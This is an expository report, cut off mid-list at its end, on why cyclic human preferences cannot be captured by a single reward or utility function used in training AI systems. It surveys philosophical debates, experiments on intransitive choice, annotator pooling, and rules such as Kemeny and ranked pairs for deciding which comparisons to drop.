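# Turning Cyclic Human Preferences into One AI Objective: Which Comparisons Are Lost

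## Preference cycles and why no single score can hold them

A preference cycle is a set of comparisons that leads back to its start, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists have mostly treated such cycles as errors of judgment, but some philosophers hold that a person can have good reasons for every comparison in a cycle. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because developers train many AI systems on human comparisons, and the usual training objective gives each outcome one number. If A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's, so a developer who builds such an objective from a cycle has to override at least one comparison.

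The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference cycle that the philosopher George Schumm devised. A shopper is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 because it has the nicer red ball and finds their green and blue balls equally good. The shopper also prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, with the other colours equal in each case. Each preference has a sensible reason, but the reason changes from pair to pair.

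The case depends on the shopper liking the red ball in box 1 more than the one in box 2, yet finding the red ball in box 3 just as attractive as either. This is odd, but people do judge this way when differences are small. For example, a coffee drinker can't taste one extra grain of sugar but can taste a thousand.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical study of training language models on human preferences, similarly explains that human judgments form cycles because different attributes matter most in different comparisons.

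### Why the numbers fail

A preference here is a person's own evaluation of one option relative to another. A strict preference for A over B rules out both a tie and a preference for B over A. Transitivity requires A to rank above C whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C.

A utility function u gives each option a number, so that the person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so any rescaling that keeps the order works equally well. The machine learning counterpart is a reward function, which scores a system's outputs or behaviour. Training pushes the system to maximise that score. In this report, the compiled objective is the single utility or reward function that a developer makes from a set of human comparisons.

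The proof that no compiled objective can hold a cycle takes two lines.

Suppose that u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A).
The first two inequalities give u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third.

A single score cannot represent a longer cycle either. Scoring each option on several qualities does not help if the system then adds the scores together, because the sum is again one number. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the more elaborate reward models developers have proposed still assume transitivity if they use a scalar score or a linear combination for the final decision.

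The proof applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training language models on human choices. In RLHF, people choose between two responses at a time, and developers fit a reward function to the choices. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) observes that such a reward cannot capture a cycle in which people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time.

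### Strengths and the cycle sum

People also prefer some things more strongly than others, and the usual measure of this strength is the log odds. If a person picks A over B with probability p, the strength of A over B is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). An even split has strength 0. Strength 1 corresponds to picking A about 73% of the time, strength 2 to 88%, and strength 4 to 98%. Reversing the comparison changes the sign, so if A over B has strength 4, B over A has strength −4.

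The Bradley–Terry model, which most RLHF systems use, says that the strength of A over B equals the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B). This asks much more of the data than getting the order right. Go once round a loop of three options and add up the score differences:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

The cycle sum of a loop is the total of the preference strengths around it. If each strength is the difference between two options' scores, every score in the loop is added once and subtracted once, so the cycle sum is zero. Scores can therefore reproduce the strengths exactly only if every cycle sum is zero.

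Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a single set of scores fits the preferences if and only if all cycle sums are zero, provided that the comparisons link all the options together and no choice is completely certain. If one option has the score 0, every other option's score is the sum of the strengths along a path of comparisons that leads to it. When all cycle sums are zero, every path to an option gives the same score. The scores are then unique, apart from a constant added to all of them.

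Comparisons can fail this test without containing any preference cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, people choose A over B with strength 0.1, B over C with strength 0.5, and A over C with strength 0.1. The order is A, B, C. But scores that matched the first two strengths would put A ahead of C by 0.6, while people put it ahead by only 0.1, so the cycle sum is 0.5. Xing attributes this to uneven attention, since the difference between B and C is easier to notice than the one between A and C. A nonzero cycle sum by itself is therefore weak evidence that anyone has cyclic values.

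Real data fail the test too, though by a small margin. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare the answers of two language models, and kept 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part of the strengths, which no scores could reproduce, made up 4.2% of the total (measured in squared strengths, with more weight on pairs that drew more votes). Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the excess over noise was only borderline significant. No individual loop of three models stood out. The votes also pool many people and prompts, and pooled votes can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do.

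### A three-option example

One example can carry the rest of the argument. A person prefers:

- A over B with strength 4
- B over C with strength 2
- C over A with strength 1

The cycle sum is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. Scores that matched the two stronger comparisons would put A above C by 6, but the person puts C above A by 1. These differ by 7, which is the cycle sum.

No scores can preserve all three preferences, so the compiled objective must sacrifice at least one, either by reversing it or by turning it into a tie. The table lists some of the possibilities.

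| Order of the scores | Keeps | Reverses | Flattens to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | A over B, B over C | C over A (strength 1) | – |
| C, then A, then B | C over A, A over B | B over C (strength 2) | – |
| B, then C, then A | B over C, C over A | A over B (strength 4) | – |
| A and B level, then C | B over C | C over A (strength 1) | A over B (strength 4) |
| All three level | – | – | all three |

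A single score cannot tie the two options in the weakest comparison and preserve the other two comparisons. If A and C have the same score, then B scores above both, below both, or the same as both. Putting B above or below them reverses one of its two comparisons. The only objective that reverses nothing gives all three options the same score, so it provides no basis for choosing between them. Procedures that delete a comparison, or fit scores to all of them at once, amount to different ways of choosing among such orders.

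### Could the cycle be right?

If every preference cycle were a mistake, discarding a comparison to break it would lose nothing. The best-known argument that some cycles are not mistakes comes from the philosopher Larry Temkin, whose *Rethinking the Good* (2014) contrasts two views of value. On the first, the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on the outcome's own features. Each outcome then has a degree of goodness that could in principle be marked on a number line, and "better than" is transitive because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. A single objective would only have to record those numbers correctly.

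On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter in judging an outcome, or how much they matter, depends on the alternative it is compared with. A factor that decides the comparison between A and B may be irrelevant when comparing A and C. Temkin argues that many ideals people care about work this way, and that if they do, there is no reason to expect "better than, all things considered" to be transitive.

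Spectrum arguments are meant to give examples of such value. Suppose a very long life has sixteen mosquito bites a month, and the discomfort of the sixteenth bite is replaced with a slightly more intense pain that lasts, say, a third as long. Almost everyone counts that as an improvement. Each further exchange of this kind makes the pain a little worse and much shorter, until the life contains two years of excruciating torture in place of the sixteenth bite. Almost everyone thinks this life is far worse than the first, even though each step counted as an improvement. Temkin estimates from years of lecture audiences that over 95% of people agree with each judgment.

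Temkin argues that people use different criteria depending on how far apart two options are on the spectrum. When comparing neighbours, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. When comparing the two ends, they refuse to add up small pains, because torture wrecks part of a life and a mosquito bite does not. Temkin once concluded from this that transitivity is false. In 2014 Temkin more cautiously held that transitivity and the two judgments about pain cannot all be true and that each is very hard to give up, without saying which to reject.

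Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, builds a spectrum whose first outcome combines one year of agony with three years of ecstasy, chosen so that the whole is neither good nor bad. Each later outcome keeps the ecstasy but makes the pain milder and twice as long. Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, and after a few steps they seem plainly bad. Anything worse than a bad outcome is also bad, so the last outcome must be bad. Yet by the usual judgment it is better than the first, which is not bad. Nebel takes this to be impossible and rejects the spectrum arguments. Hájek and Rabinowicz also reject them, arguing that some of the steps are only "almost better", a relation that permits cycles, while the argument needs every step to be "better".

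In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, the philosopher Toby Handfield does not dispute the comparative view of value, but he denies that it threatens transitivity. He illustrates this with an invented relation. One object is "more fleepish" than another if it is at least two inches taller; otherwise the pair has no ranking. No object has a degree of fleepishness by itself, since the relation exists only between pairs. Yet the relation is transitive. If one object is at least two inches taller than a second, and the second is at least two inches taller than a third, then the first is more fleepish than the third.

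Handfield also asks which options were available when a person made each judgment. Suppose someone judges A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, each time with only those two options available. These are judgments about three different menus. When all three options are on one menu, the person's ranking may be transitive. This reply has some bearing on preference data for AI, since annotators usually see two responses at a time. We can't infer from a cycle in their answers how they would have judged all three responses together.

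Handfield thinks that anyone who keeps both comparative value and transitivity probably has to accept that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (Handfield, 2013) answers spectrum arguments along these lines, with a rule of thumb that favours the status quo when options are incommensurable. A developer's score can then respect every preference in a person's incomplete but transitive ranking, but it also ranks or ties the pairs that the person left open, which adds judgments the person never made.

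A cycle can also arise without comparative value, from the rule for combining qualities, even when each quality gives a consistent ranking. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz imagines three philosophers with fixed marks for depth, elegance and funniness: Dina has 10, 0 and 1, Ellie has 5, 2 and 0, and Fumi has 0, 1 and 2. If the better philosopher is the one who wins on most qualities, Dina beats Ellie, Ellie beats Fumi, and Fumi beats Dina. Adding the marks gives totals of 11, 7 and 3, which removes the cycle but also loses Fumi's win over Dina. Muñoz does not recommend this majority rule for values, since it ignores how large each difference is.

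The most direct defence of cycles concerns preferences, not whether one outcome is objectively better than another. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) describes Fred choosing lunch. Fred prefers a $4 plate of spaghetti to a $2 slice of pizza, because the spaghetti is much better and an extra $2 hardly matters to him. For the same reason, he prefers a $6 saltimbocca, a veal dish, to the spaghetti. But he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca, because the saltimbocca costs $4 more and that difference does matter to him.

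Baumann attaches numbers to the differences. Moving from pizza to spaghetti gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money, as does moving from spaghetti to saltimbocca. Moving from saltimbocca back to pizza loses 0.6 in taste and gains 0.799 in money. The three net advantages are 0.299, 0.299 and 0.199, all positive, so the preferences form a cycle. The taste differences add up to zero around the loop, so ordinary scores could represent Fred's taste. The whole cycle sum of 0.797 comes from money, because a $4 difference matters far more to Fred than two $2 differences combined.

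Baumann claims only that Fred is not irrational, and leaves open whether rationality could ever demand a cycle like Fred's. Baumann accepts that someone who judges fruit by taste alone and still has cyclic preferences is making a mistake. Baumann also accepts that nothing bad is better than something good, so the options in an acceptable cycle must be all good or all bad. The obvious objection is that Fred should first give each lunch a value and then compare the values. Baumann answers that options have no absolute utility, only advantages over one another. Much of the disagreement depends on whether that is true, which remains an open question.

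### Why designers still want one score

A single score gives a system something to maximise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that RLHF and several related methods rely on the assumption that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, and then optimise that function to produce the desired behaviour. A preference cycle has no best option to maximise, because for every option in it there is another that the person likes better. Baumann advises Fred simply to pick one.

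Scores also take less computation than pairwise comparisons and are easier to reuse. A system that scores 100 candidate responses makes 100 evaluations, while one that compares every pair makes 4,950. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* gives this quadratic growth in evaluations as the main drawback of earlier pairwise models, which could represent cycles. Because a reward function is separate from the system that uses it, one team can fit it and another can use it to train a different model.

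The oldest argument for transitive preferences is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a preferred stamp. Starting with A, the collector pays a dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. The collector now has the original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. An agent that maximises a single score that includes money is safe from this, because it accepts only trades that raise the score, and ending up with the same stamp and less money would lower it.

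The argument proves less than it seems to because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it assumes that the collector will always pay something for a preferred swap, whatever has happened before. Baumann replies that a sensible person would notice the pattern and stop trading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agency does not require the global consistency of expected utility theory, and that designers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only locally.

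Even where the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle the designer's main choice, which is which preference to reverse. In the three-option example, a score that reverses the preference of strength 4 stops the pump just as well as one that reverses the preference of strength 1.

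## Deciding whether a cycle is an error or a value

A developer who finds a preference cycle should work out where it came from before breaking it, because breaking it could discard a judgment the person would stand by rather than a mistake. In the three-option example, if the person chose C over A by accident, the order A, B, C keeps everything they really prefer. But if the accident was choosing A over B, the same order keeps the mistake and discards their real preference for C over A, even though it reverses only the weakest comparison.

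Cycles have at least five sources, and each calls for its own test.

| Source of the cycle | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Repeat the question | The cycle fades as answers accumulate |
| Framing or limited attention | Allow more time, or change the display | The cycle shrinks or disappears |
| Pooling of people who disagree | Separate the annotators | No individual's answers form a cycle |
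| Options described too coarsely | Redescribe the options | A detail the person cares about removes the cycle |
| Considerations that change with the pair | Show the person the cycle | The person keeps every comparison and can explain each one |

### Repeating the question

Someone who has no preference among three options and chooses at random from each pair will produce a cycle one time in four, so a single round of answers is weak evidence of what a person prefers.

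*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reports the best-known experiment designed to rule out noise. It used five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so gamble e gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the prize in digits but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing a with e.

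Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed to choose in this way. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. This loop's cycle sum is about 7.7. Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky judged five of these results statistically significant.

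Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person whose preferences are always transitive can produce the same pattern if those preferences change from day to day. They imagine an academic adviser who, given two of three possible places to meet a student, picks the one closer to that day's classroom. From closest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, the adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, even though the ranking on any given day is transitive.

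A limit on the choice probabilities separates some real cycles from this kind of drift. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three comparisons "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2, however often a person switches between rankings. The adviser's add up to exactly 2. In the three-option example, the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73, which add up to 2.59, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce them.

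Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit, in an equivalent form, to Tversky's data. Six of the eight students exceeded it, but only one by more than sampling error could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and again 20 choices per pair. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices, both from the same student, broke the limit significantly, and chance alone would produce two or three.

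These results undercut Tversky's statistics, but they don't show that cyclic preferences are absent. Someone who steadily but mildly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, choosing the preferred option 60% of the time, stays within the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues put the test's power at about 77%, but that figure is an average over alternatives they drew at random, so it is a poor guide to how often the test would detect the particular pattern Tversky predicted.

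Response times offer another way to separate noise from preference. People usually decide slowly and make the most errors when two options are close. If noise caused most cycles, most cycles should contain at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked this in two existing sets of repeated choices between gambles. In one, 54% of the violations of transitivity involved only fast choices, and in the other 90% did. Using a stricter version of the test, they conclude that a substantial share of the violations cannot be explained by any model combining transitive preferences with noise. The most common pattern resembled Tversky's. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance for a much larger prize.

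Some people probably have stable cycles, though fewer than Tversky's result suggested. But a stable cycle doesn't necessarily express a value, because a person can apply a careless shortcut quickly and consistently.

### Allowing more time and changing the display

Tversky's cards made prizes easier to compare than chances, and the size of the steps between gambles also affected how often people showed the cyclic pattern. Another 36 students each saw three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern on the original set, but only six did when Tversky doubled the steps between the chances, and eight did when he shrank the steps between the prizes to 10 cents. The drop fits the idea that people overlook differences that are hard to see, which is how Xing explains nonzero cycle sums in comparison data. But some change could also be expected if the pattern came entirely from what people value,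 since the gambles were different.

A fair test removes the suspected cause of error and keeps everything else the same. The experimenter could print "7/24" and "8/24" on the cards and give people as long as they like. If they still treat the difference as negligible, inattention is no longer a good explanation. Asking people to rate each option separately would not be a fair test, because numerical ratings can't form a cycle even if the person's preferences do.

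A cycle may not be a mistake even when a shortcut explains it. Tversky doubted that the students were irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time saves effort and usually approximates well what a person wants. It fails when someone designs the options to exploit it, as Tversky had done.

### Separating the annotators

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet gave the classic case of a cycle that comes from pooling alone. It needs only three voters, who here are three annotators comparing responses A, B and C.

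| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | – | A | B | C |

Each majority is two to one, so each comparison has strength 0.69 and the cycle sum is 2.08. The rankings match the adviser's on the three teaching days, with people in place of days.

The test is to look at each annotator's answers separately. It works only if the same annotator judged all three pairs, so a developer who splits the pairs among different people can't run it afterwards.

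When a cycle comes from pooling, a developer who removes it is choosing between people rather than correcting an error, because every comparison in the table is a considered judgment by two annotators. A compiled objective with the order A, B, C matches all of annotator 1's preferences but overrules annotators 2 and 3, who both prefer C to A. The other two ways of breaking the cycle favour annotator 2 or annotator 3 in the same way. Since the strengths are equal, the data give no reason to choose one of the three over the others.

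In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that pooled cycles are almost unavoidable under certain assumptions. There are at least three annotators, and each ranks n responses to a prompt with no ties or cycles. They draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general version, called the Luce model, each response has a weight between two fixed positive bounds. An annotator picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

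Under either version, the probability that the majority preferences contain a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. (In the Luce version they depend on the number of annotators and the bounds on the weights.) The quantity that grows is n, the number of responses. The number of annotators can stay at three.

This result concerns only the chance of finding at least one cycle anywhere, so it is weaker than it may sound. A hundred responses contain 161,700 sets of three, and one cyclic set is enough. Liu and colleagues found by simulation that with only three responses, about 6% of the possible ways of dividing a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. The result also depends on the bounds on the weights, which prevent any response from being overwhelmingly better than the others. Cycles should be rarer when responses differ greatly in quality and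 everyone can tell.

A cycle among poor responses would do little harm if one good response won a majority against every other response. But Liu and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, the probability that any response does this tends to zero as n grows. With three annotators, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

### Redescribing the options

Some cycles arise because one label covers two different outcomes. John Broome discusses an example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home.

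These choices form a cycle as long as "home" is a single option. For Maurice, though, staying at home after turning down Rome is different from staying at home after turning down the mountains, since only the latter is cowardly. With the two kept apart, his ranking is:

1. Home, when Rome was available
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when mountaineering was available

The cycle is gone, and scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 reproduce all his choices.

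Redescribing each option to include the alternative it was compared with can remove any cycle. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three options become six outcomes, such as "A when B was available" and "A when C was available". Scoring the three chosen outcomes 1 and the three rejected outcomes 0 fits the preferences perfectly, and the same method would fit the opposite choices just as well. In general, n options become n(n − 1) outcomes, and each outcome appears in only one comparison, so no set of answers can produce a contradiction. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the person's preferences are consistent.

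Such a utility function also gives almost no guidance, because it only stores the original comparisons in another form. When A, B and C are all available, the outcomes are new ones, such as "A when B and C were available", and have no scores. Adding a fourth option creates the same problem. A language model can choose among a vast number of possible responses, so a reward that depends on which single alternative it rejected gives it no definite quantity to maximise.

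Broome restricts redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's case qualifies if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. The case is harder to make for Fred, the diner with cyclic lunch preferences in Baumann's example. He gets the same slice of pizza for the same $2 whether he turned down the spaghetti or the saltimbocca, and it isn't obvious why he should care which one he turned down. The restriction makes redescription useful again, but someone still has to judge which reasons are good, which was much of the original dispute.

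A developer can test a proposed redescription by checking whether the person recognises the added detail as important and whether it predicts choices that the developer did not use to find it. If cowardice explains Maurice's cycle, he should also dislike staying at home after refusing a parachute jump. A detail that explains only the three original choices probably just relabels them.

### Showing people their own cycle

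Cycles are hardest to dismiss as errors when the important considerations really do change from pair to pair. Tversky studied a person who compares two options attribute by attribute, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. He proved that with three or more attributes, the resulting preferences are sure to be transitive only if every conversion is linear, so that doubling a difference doubles its importance. With two attributes, the conversions can curve, but they must have the same shape apart from a change of scale. Fred breaks the two-attribute condition because his conversion is linear for taste but not for money. Baumann specifies that Fred notices the price differences, so giving him more time would not help. Baumann also thinks that most important choices involve several attributes, at least one of which is not linear, in which case rational cycles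 could be common.

The natural test is to show people their cycle and ask whether they want to change anything. Tversky interviewed students after a second experiment, in which they chose between college applicants. None had realised that their preferences were intransitive. One responded, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule that might have produced the cycle, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". The student's verdict seemed to depend on whether the conversation was about the cycle or the reasons behind it.

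Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this question in an experiment with 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State undergraduates. They first asked the subjects which rules they wanted their choices to follow. If a subject picked transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could apply the rule to select A over C automatically, with real money at stake. Transitivity was picked by 83% of subjects. Only 11% picked a deliberately perverse rule under which C would be selected over A, which suggests that most people were not simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered.

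The subjects then chose between lotteries, and 43% of those who had picked transitivity broke it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the rule next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. In the 41 cases involving transitivity:

- 66% ended with the subject changing the choices to fit the rule
- 5% ended with the subject dropping the rule
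- 17% stayed inconsistent
- 12% ended in some other combination of changes

By contrast, subjects who picked the perverse rule and then broke it never changed their choices to fit it, and they dropped the rule in 11 of those 22 cases.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each of the six rules in the study. They found only two rules, one of them transitivity, for which people revised their choices significantly more often for the standard version than for its perverse opposite. Their replication, with 451 participants, tested the other rule, so the finding about transitivity still depends on a few dozen cases from one laboratory.

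A newer experiment suggests instead that most violations are intentional. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the perverse rules, which they suspected made the standard ones look better. They also let every subject revise, including those who had never endorsed the rule, and showed all the choices related to a rule together. They counted a violation as a mistake if the subject later followed the rule and endorsed it, and as intentional if the subject kept breaking the rule and finally rejected it. Across four rules, about 70% of the violations they could classify clearly were intentional. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity alone.

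The choice of lotteries probably explains part of the disagreement. Herweg and colleagues deliberately used lotteries in which a person might break transitivity to avoid regret, for instance by refusing an option that would look terrible if a particular number came up. How much someone might regret a choice depends on what the alternative would have paid, so it changes with the pair being compared. People seem more willing to stand by a cycle when they have this kind of reason for it. The experiments also covered different groups, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures include only people who had already said they wanted to be transitive. A developer can't use either figure as a general rate at which cycles are mistakes, and so has to ask about the particular cycle.

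How the developer asks will affect the answer. Most of Tversky's students believed that people should be transitive, so some people may give up a preference only because they have learned that it breaks a rule. Others may keep a cycle because they haven't understood the problem or are tired of answering questions. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) deals with misunderstanding by breaking each inconsistency into steps small enough to be self-evident before people reconsider. Showing people the reasons for each comparison alongside the cycle would also help, given how Tversky's student reacted. Even then, a few minutes of reconsideration is much less than the long reflection that some proposals for idealizing preferences involve.

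When people do revise, their answers also show which comparison was wrong. In the three-option example, a person who withdraws "C over A" leaves the order A, B, C, which the developer can use without discarding any preference the person still holds. A person who withdraws "A over B" leaves B, C, A. Because "A over B" was the strongest of the three preferences, the developer could not have learned from the strengths that it was the mistaken one.

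## Breaking a cycle by deleting comparisons

Sometimes a developer can't ask the person which comparison in a cycle is wrong, or the person stands by all of them. A developer who still wants a single score then has to choose which comparison to give up. The most direct approach is to delete comparisons until no cycle is left.

We can draw each option as a point and each preference as an arrow from the preferred option to the other. A cycle is then a loop of arrows. In the three-option example, the arrows run from A to B (strength 4), from B to C (strength 2) and from C back to A (strength 1).

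Deleting an arrow normally has the same result as reversing it. Without the arrow from C to A, the other two arrows still put A above C. This also holds for larger sets of comparisons if every deletion was necessary, meaning that restoring any one deleted arrow would close a loop. The remaining arrows then already form a path in the opposite direction, so any score that agrees with them reverses the deleted comparison.

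### Four rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to pick the ranking that reverses the fewest comparisons. Statisticians call this ranking a Slater order, and computer scientists call the smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every loop a minimum feedback arc set. In the three-option example, three of the six possible rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB) reverse one comparison each, and the other three reverse two each. The rule therefore leaves a three-way tie in which any option could come first.

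Kemeny's rule, in the weighted form used here, adds up the strengths of the comparisons that each ranking reverses and picks the ranking with the lowest total. The total is 1 for A > B > C, 2 for C > A > B, and 4 for B > C > A. The other three rankings have totals of 3, 5 and 6. The rule therefore picks A > B > C and drops the comparison that put C over A.

Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, explain why log odds are a natural measure of cost here. Take the likelihood of a ranking to be the product, over all pairs, of the probability that the person picks the higher-ranked option. Then

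log likelihood = constant − total strength reversed

so the ranking that reverses the least strength is also the most likely one. In the three-option example, A, B, C is 2.7 times as likely as C, A, B and 20 times as likely as B, C, A.

This justification assumes that the person has one true ranking and that choices against it are noise. If the cycle reflects what the person values, there is no true ranking to estimate. Also, log odds measure how reliably someone makes a choice, which can differ from how much the choice matters to them. A shopper may pick the cheaper of two identical pens every time but hardly care about the difference in price.

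Ranked pairs, a voting rule devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, goes through the comparisons from strongest to weakest and keeps each one unless it would close a loop:

1. Keep A over B (strength 4).
2. Keep B over C (strength 2).
3. Drop C over A (strength 1), because A is already above C.

The result is again A, B, C. The developer can also use the same method but accept comparisons in order of arrival. The first two never conflict, so the last to arrive is always dropped. If A over B arrives last, the ranking is B, C, A, and the strongest preference is lost.

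| Rule | What it minimises or protects | Ranking | Sacrificed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest reversals | Number of reversals | Three-way tie | Any one of the three |
| Kemeny's rule | Total strength reversed | A, B, C | C over A |
| Ranked pairs | The strongest comparisons | A, B, C | C over A |
| Order of arrival | The earliest comparisons | Depends on the order | Whichever arrives last |

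Both strength-based rules need accurate estimates of strength. Suppose a developer asks about each pair 20 times, as Tversky did. The true probabilities are about 0.88 for B over C and 0.73 for C over A. By chance, the person will choose C over A more often than B over C in about 8% of such experiments, and equally often in another 8%. When C over A is chosen more often, both rules will usually drop B over C and put C at the top, even though the person's true probabilities are the same.

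### When the rules disagree

With more options, counting reversals and adding up strengths can lead to opposite conclusions. *Close and Sort* gives an example with four options and these preferences:

- C over A with strength 25
- A over B with strength 15
- A over D with strength 8
- D over C with strength 6
- B over C with strength 5
- B over D with strength 2

Every loop includes the preference for C over A, so reversing that one comparison breaks them all. The rule of fewest reversals therefore gives the ranking A, B, D, C. But C over A is by far the strongest preference, with a weight of 25. Kemeny's rule keeps it and instead reverses B over C and D over C, which have a combined weight of 11. The resulting ranking is C, A, B, D, which moves C from last to first.

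Liu, Chen and Yan also measured how often this kind of conflict arises in randomly generated strengths, using 2,000 sets of options at each size. The ranking with the fewest reversals failed to minimise the strength reversed in 14.7% of sets with four options, 35.5% with ten and 63.6% with 32. These figures depend on how the researchers generated the strengths, so they are a poor guide to the rate in human data.

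Ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule give the same ranking in the four-option example, but they differ if the strength of C over A drops from 25 to 10 and everything else stays the same. Kemeny's rule then switches to A, B, D, C, because this reverses only C over A, with a strength of 10, while keeping C over A still means reversing comparisons with a total strength of 11. Ranked pairs still gives C, A, B, D, because it processes C over A before the two weaker comparisons that conflict with it.

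Kemeny's rule allows several weak preferences to outweigh a strong one together, but ranked pairs does not. Temkin's spectrum arguments depend on a similar question about whether many small pains can add up to something worse than torture, so a developer can't treat the choice between these rules as purely technical.

### Ties and path dependence

A ranking can be arbitrary because the rule allows several equally good rankings, or because of path dependence, meaning that the result depends on the order in which the developer considered the comparisons.

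Fewest reversals has no path dependence, since it gives the same three tied rankings however the data are arranged, but the developer still has to choose among them. Order of arrival always gives a single ranking, but which one depends on the order. The three comparisons can arrive in six orders, and each of the three rankings results from two of them. If the order is random, the rule deletes the preference of strength 4 one time in three.

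Software can hide a tie by returning only one of the tied rankings. A program that checks rankings alphabetically and keeps the first one with the fewest reversals will always return A, B, C. Swapping the labels of A and B makes the same program put a different option first. A developer can test whether the result depends on the order of the comparisons or the labels by shuffling the comparisons, relabelling the options and running the procedure again. If the answer changes, the person's preferences did not determine it.

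Ranked pairs depends less on the order in which comparisons arrive because it considers the strongest ones first. But when strengths are equal, as in Condorcet's example of three annotators, it needs a tie-breaking rule. If the developer takes the oldest comparison first, the result depends on arrival order again.

Path dependence is hardest to notice when a program assumes transitivity in choosing which comparisons to ask for. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, many sorting programs infer that A beats C without asking. The person in the three-option example would therefore never get to report preferring C to A. Starting with a different pair would have hidden a different preference. Because the recorded comparisons contain no cycle, checking the data later cannot reveal the loss.

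A developer may have reason to favour earlier comparisons, for example if people tire and answer carelessly towards the end of a session, or later ones, if people learn what they want as they go. The developer could then deliberately use the dates of the comparisons, but the order in which a database happens to return its rows is no reason to favour one comparison over another.

### What the fewest-reversals rule preserves

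The pseudonymous researcher niplav studies this rule in detail in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions are the standard ones under which a utility function can represent a person's preferences, and they include transitivity and completeness (every pair is ranked). For choices without risk, niplav looks for the complete rankings that can be reached from the original preferences by adding and removing the fewest arrows.

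This sounds more general than deleting arrows, since it also fills in missing comparisons. But niplav proves that it gives the same results as a two-step procedure:

1. Remove a minimum feedback arc set.
2. List every complete ranking that agrees with the remaining arrows, and repeat for every other minimum feedback arc set.

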